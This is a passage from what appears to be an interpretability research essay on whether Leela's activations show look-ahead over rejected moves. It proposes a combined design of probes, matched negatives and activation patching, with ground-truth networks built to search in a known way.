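Matching options on one property isn't enough. The two queen moves that end up tied in the earlier Leela puzzle differ in type and engine score, as well as in whether they ever led. The decoy paths that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used have a similar weakness, since a model could distinguish them from the unused solution by where each path ends.

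Good matched negatives are the most direct test of whether activations single out the options an agent considered, but choosing them requires knowing which options those were. Researchers can only estimate this for Leela, for instance by using the logit lens to find moves that no layer favoured.

### Pattern recognition or look-ahead?

Even if a probe passes all these controls, the agent may not have considered the rejected option. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues argued that Leela's results would also fit a network that recognises multi-move patterns. Such a network might learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It would also learn exceptions, such as when a bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check.

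The pattern works only if the rook can land on h4. The network therefore has to store information about h4, and disturbing that information will hurt its choice of move, just as it would if the network looked ahead. The critic expects the two kinds of network to differ in unfamiliar positions. If training never included a piece blocking this checkmate, a pattern recogniser would miss the bishop's defence, but a network that looks ahead would find it by going through the moves.

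Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead differ in degree. A network might learn the pattern on these exact squares, its mirror image, any rook checkmate along the h-file, or any rook checkmate at all. Each step is a little more general, and there is no obvious point where recognition becomes look-ahead. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that do similar work across many positions as evidence of fairly general mechanisms.

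The critic answered that a broader pattern is still a pattern. Jenner's view seems more useful for designing experiments, because it reduces the dispute to how far a mechanism generalises, which can be measured. But the critic also makes a real prediction about unseen defences, and patching familiar positions doesn't test it.

The critic later tried Leela on composed chess problems. Among those with a forced checkmate, Leela estimated its chance of winning at about 40% when it found the first move and about 30% when it didn't, with no sudden rise in confidence. Jenner thought the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck. That is plausible, so the test provides little evidence about easier positions where Leela finds the whole line.

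Other evidence also points to the middle of the range. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different chess network with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, which randomises the pieces' starting squares, it played worse than programs with explicit search, so its knowledge generalises less well than search does.

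Evidence about unchosen lines can help answer the narrower question of whether a network compares several lines. Jenner's post distinguishes search, which involves this comparison, from look-ahead. A network could instead follow one promising line, reject it and fall back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads. This account would become less likely if patching showed that Leela also relies on the follow-up to the safe move. Cruz's patching results already count against it in positions where two moves are nearly tied.

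This evidence doesn't easily distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead. A network that used pattern recognition to reject the knight move because of the bishop would still represent h4, so a probe could decode it. A better test would be to train a network on games without that defence, then show it a position where the bishop can block. If the network rejected the knight move, and patching the bishop's blocking square made it favour the move more, recognition of a stored exception would be a poor explanation.

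Accurate predictions after strange first moves suggest a general mechanism, since lines that begin with such moves are probably rare in training. But if the probe does equally well after every strange move, its accuracy is no evidence that the network singled out particular moves to consider.

### A combined design

The following experiment on Leela would combine counterfactual labels, the controls and patching:

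1. Find pairs of boards that differ by one piece. On both boards, Leela plays the same move A and would continue in the same way. After a rejected move B, its next move lands on h4 on one board and on e7 on the other. The experimenter gets these labels by playing B for Leela.
2. Collect pairs for two kinds of B. Favoured moves ranked first at some middle layer but lost. Matched negatives never rose above 1% at any layer, but are of the same type and have similar engine scores and final probabilities.
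3. Train a bilinear probe on lines that Leela chose in other positions. Then give it B's landing square and record whether it scores h4 or e7 higher. A decoder that knows only A and its continuation can't do better than 50%.
4. Train the same probe on raw boards, on a random copy of Leela and with shuffled lines.
5. In the trained network, replace the activations at B's follow-up square with those from the other board. Measure the change in B's logit relative to unrelated moves, at a layer where B still has a substantial probability.

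Suppose the probe scores 81% on favoured moves and 66% on matched negatives, while the best baseline scores 60% and 59%. (These numbers are invented.) The extra accuracy for favoured moves is

(81 − 60) − (66 − 59) = 14 percentage points

Leela's activations add 7 points even on the matched negatives, which are moves it apparently never favoured. The remaining 14 points of the gain are specific to favoured moves.

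| Hypothesis | Favoured moves | Matched negatives | Effect of patching on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe reconstructs the line from the board | No better than baselines | No better than baselines | None expected |
| Leela encodes relations between pieces | Better than baselines | Better by a similar amount | Small, or similar for both kinds of move |
| Leela worked out B's consequences | Clearly better than baselines | Little or no gain | B's logit falls, mainly for favoured moves |
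| Leela recognises a multi-move pattern | Clearly better for familiar patterns | Little or no gain | B's logit falls for familiar patterns |

If the probe reconstructs the line from Leela's features instead of the raw board, the results will look like those for relations between pieces. That overlap is acceptable because neither explanation requires Leela to have considered B. The last two rows differ only for unfamiliar patterns, so telling them apart would require a network with controlled training data.

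### Ground truth for "considered"

Like the existing work, this design still depends on an estimate of which moves Leela considered. Cruz selected moves by their final probabilities, and Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens. Both methods infer deliberation from the activations or outputs that deliberation is supposed to explain. If the probe failed on a move that the logit lens favoured, nobody could tell whether the probe had missed a real candidate or Leela had never evaluated the move.

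An agent built with a known search procedure would come with a separate record of the options it considered. AlphaZero's search tree is one such record, but it describes the whole program rather than the network inside it.

Researchers have also trained networks to search by writing out the steps. The model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) writes out a tree of moves with a depth of one to three and a breadth of two to five. *Beyond A\** (2024) trained transformers on records of A\* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. The records list each state that the search queued or finished examining.

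*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) provides an especially useful record of a search. Its A* search queues only the states reached by the two moves that a base model rates most likely, and a second model learns to write out the whole search by itself. States that the search examined but left out of the final plan are known rejected alternatives. The third most likely move is often a good matched negative, because it may be nearly as plausible as the top two, but the search didn't queue the state it leads to at that step.

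These models write their searches as text. A probe applied to the activations after a search may only detect words the model has already written, and a probe applied earlier uses activations from before the model has searched. Testing whether probes can detect hidden deliberation therefore requires a network that searches internally in a known way.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for training networks so that chosen internal parts carry out the steps of a specified program and other parts don't affect the output. These networks run much simpler programs than chess search, but an experimenter could specify a small game-playing program that selects two candidate moves in an early layer, evaluates their follow-ups in a middle layer and picks the better one at the end. The program would then give the list of candidates for every position without a probe.

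A second network could learn to play the same moves from a program that never evaluates follow-ups. The combined design should find extra information about the known candidates in the searching network but not in the second. The experimenter could then count the real candidates the method misses and the false ones it reports, which is currently impossible for Leela.

Success on such networks wouldn't guarantee success on Leela. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from constructed transformers may not carry over to trained ones. Failure would be more informative, because if a method can't find candidates in a network built to have them, there is little reason to trust its results on Leela.
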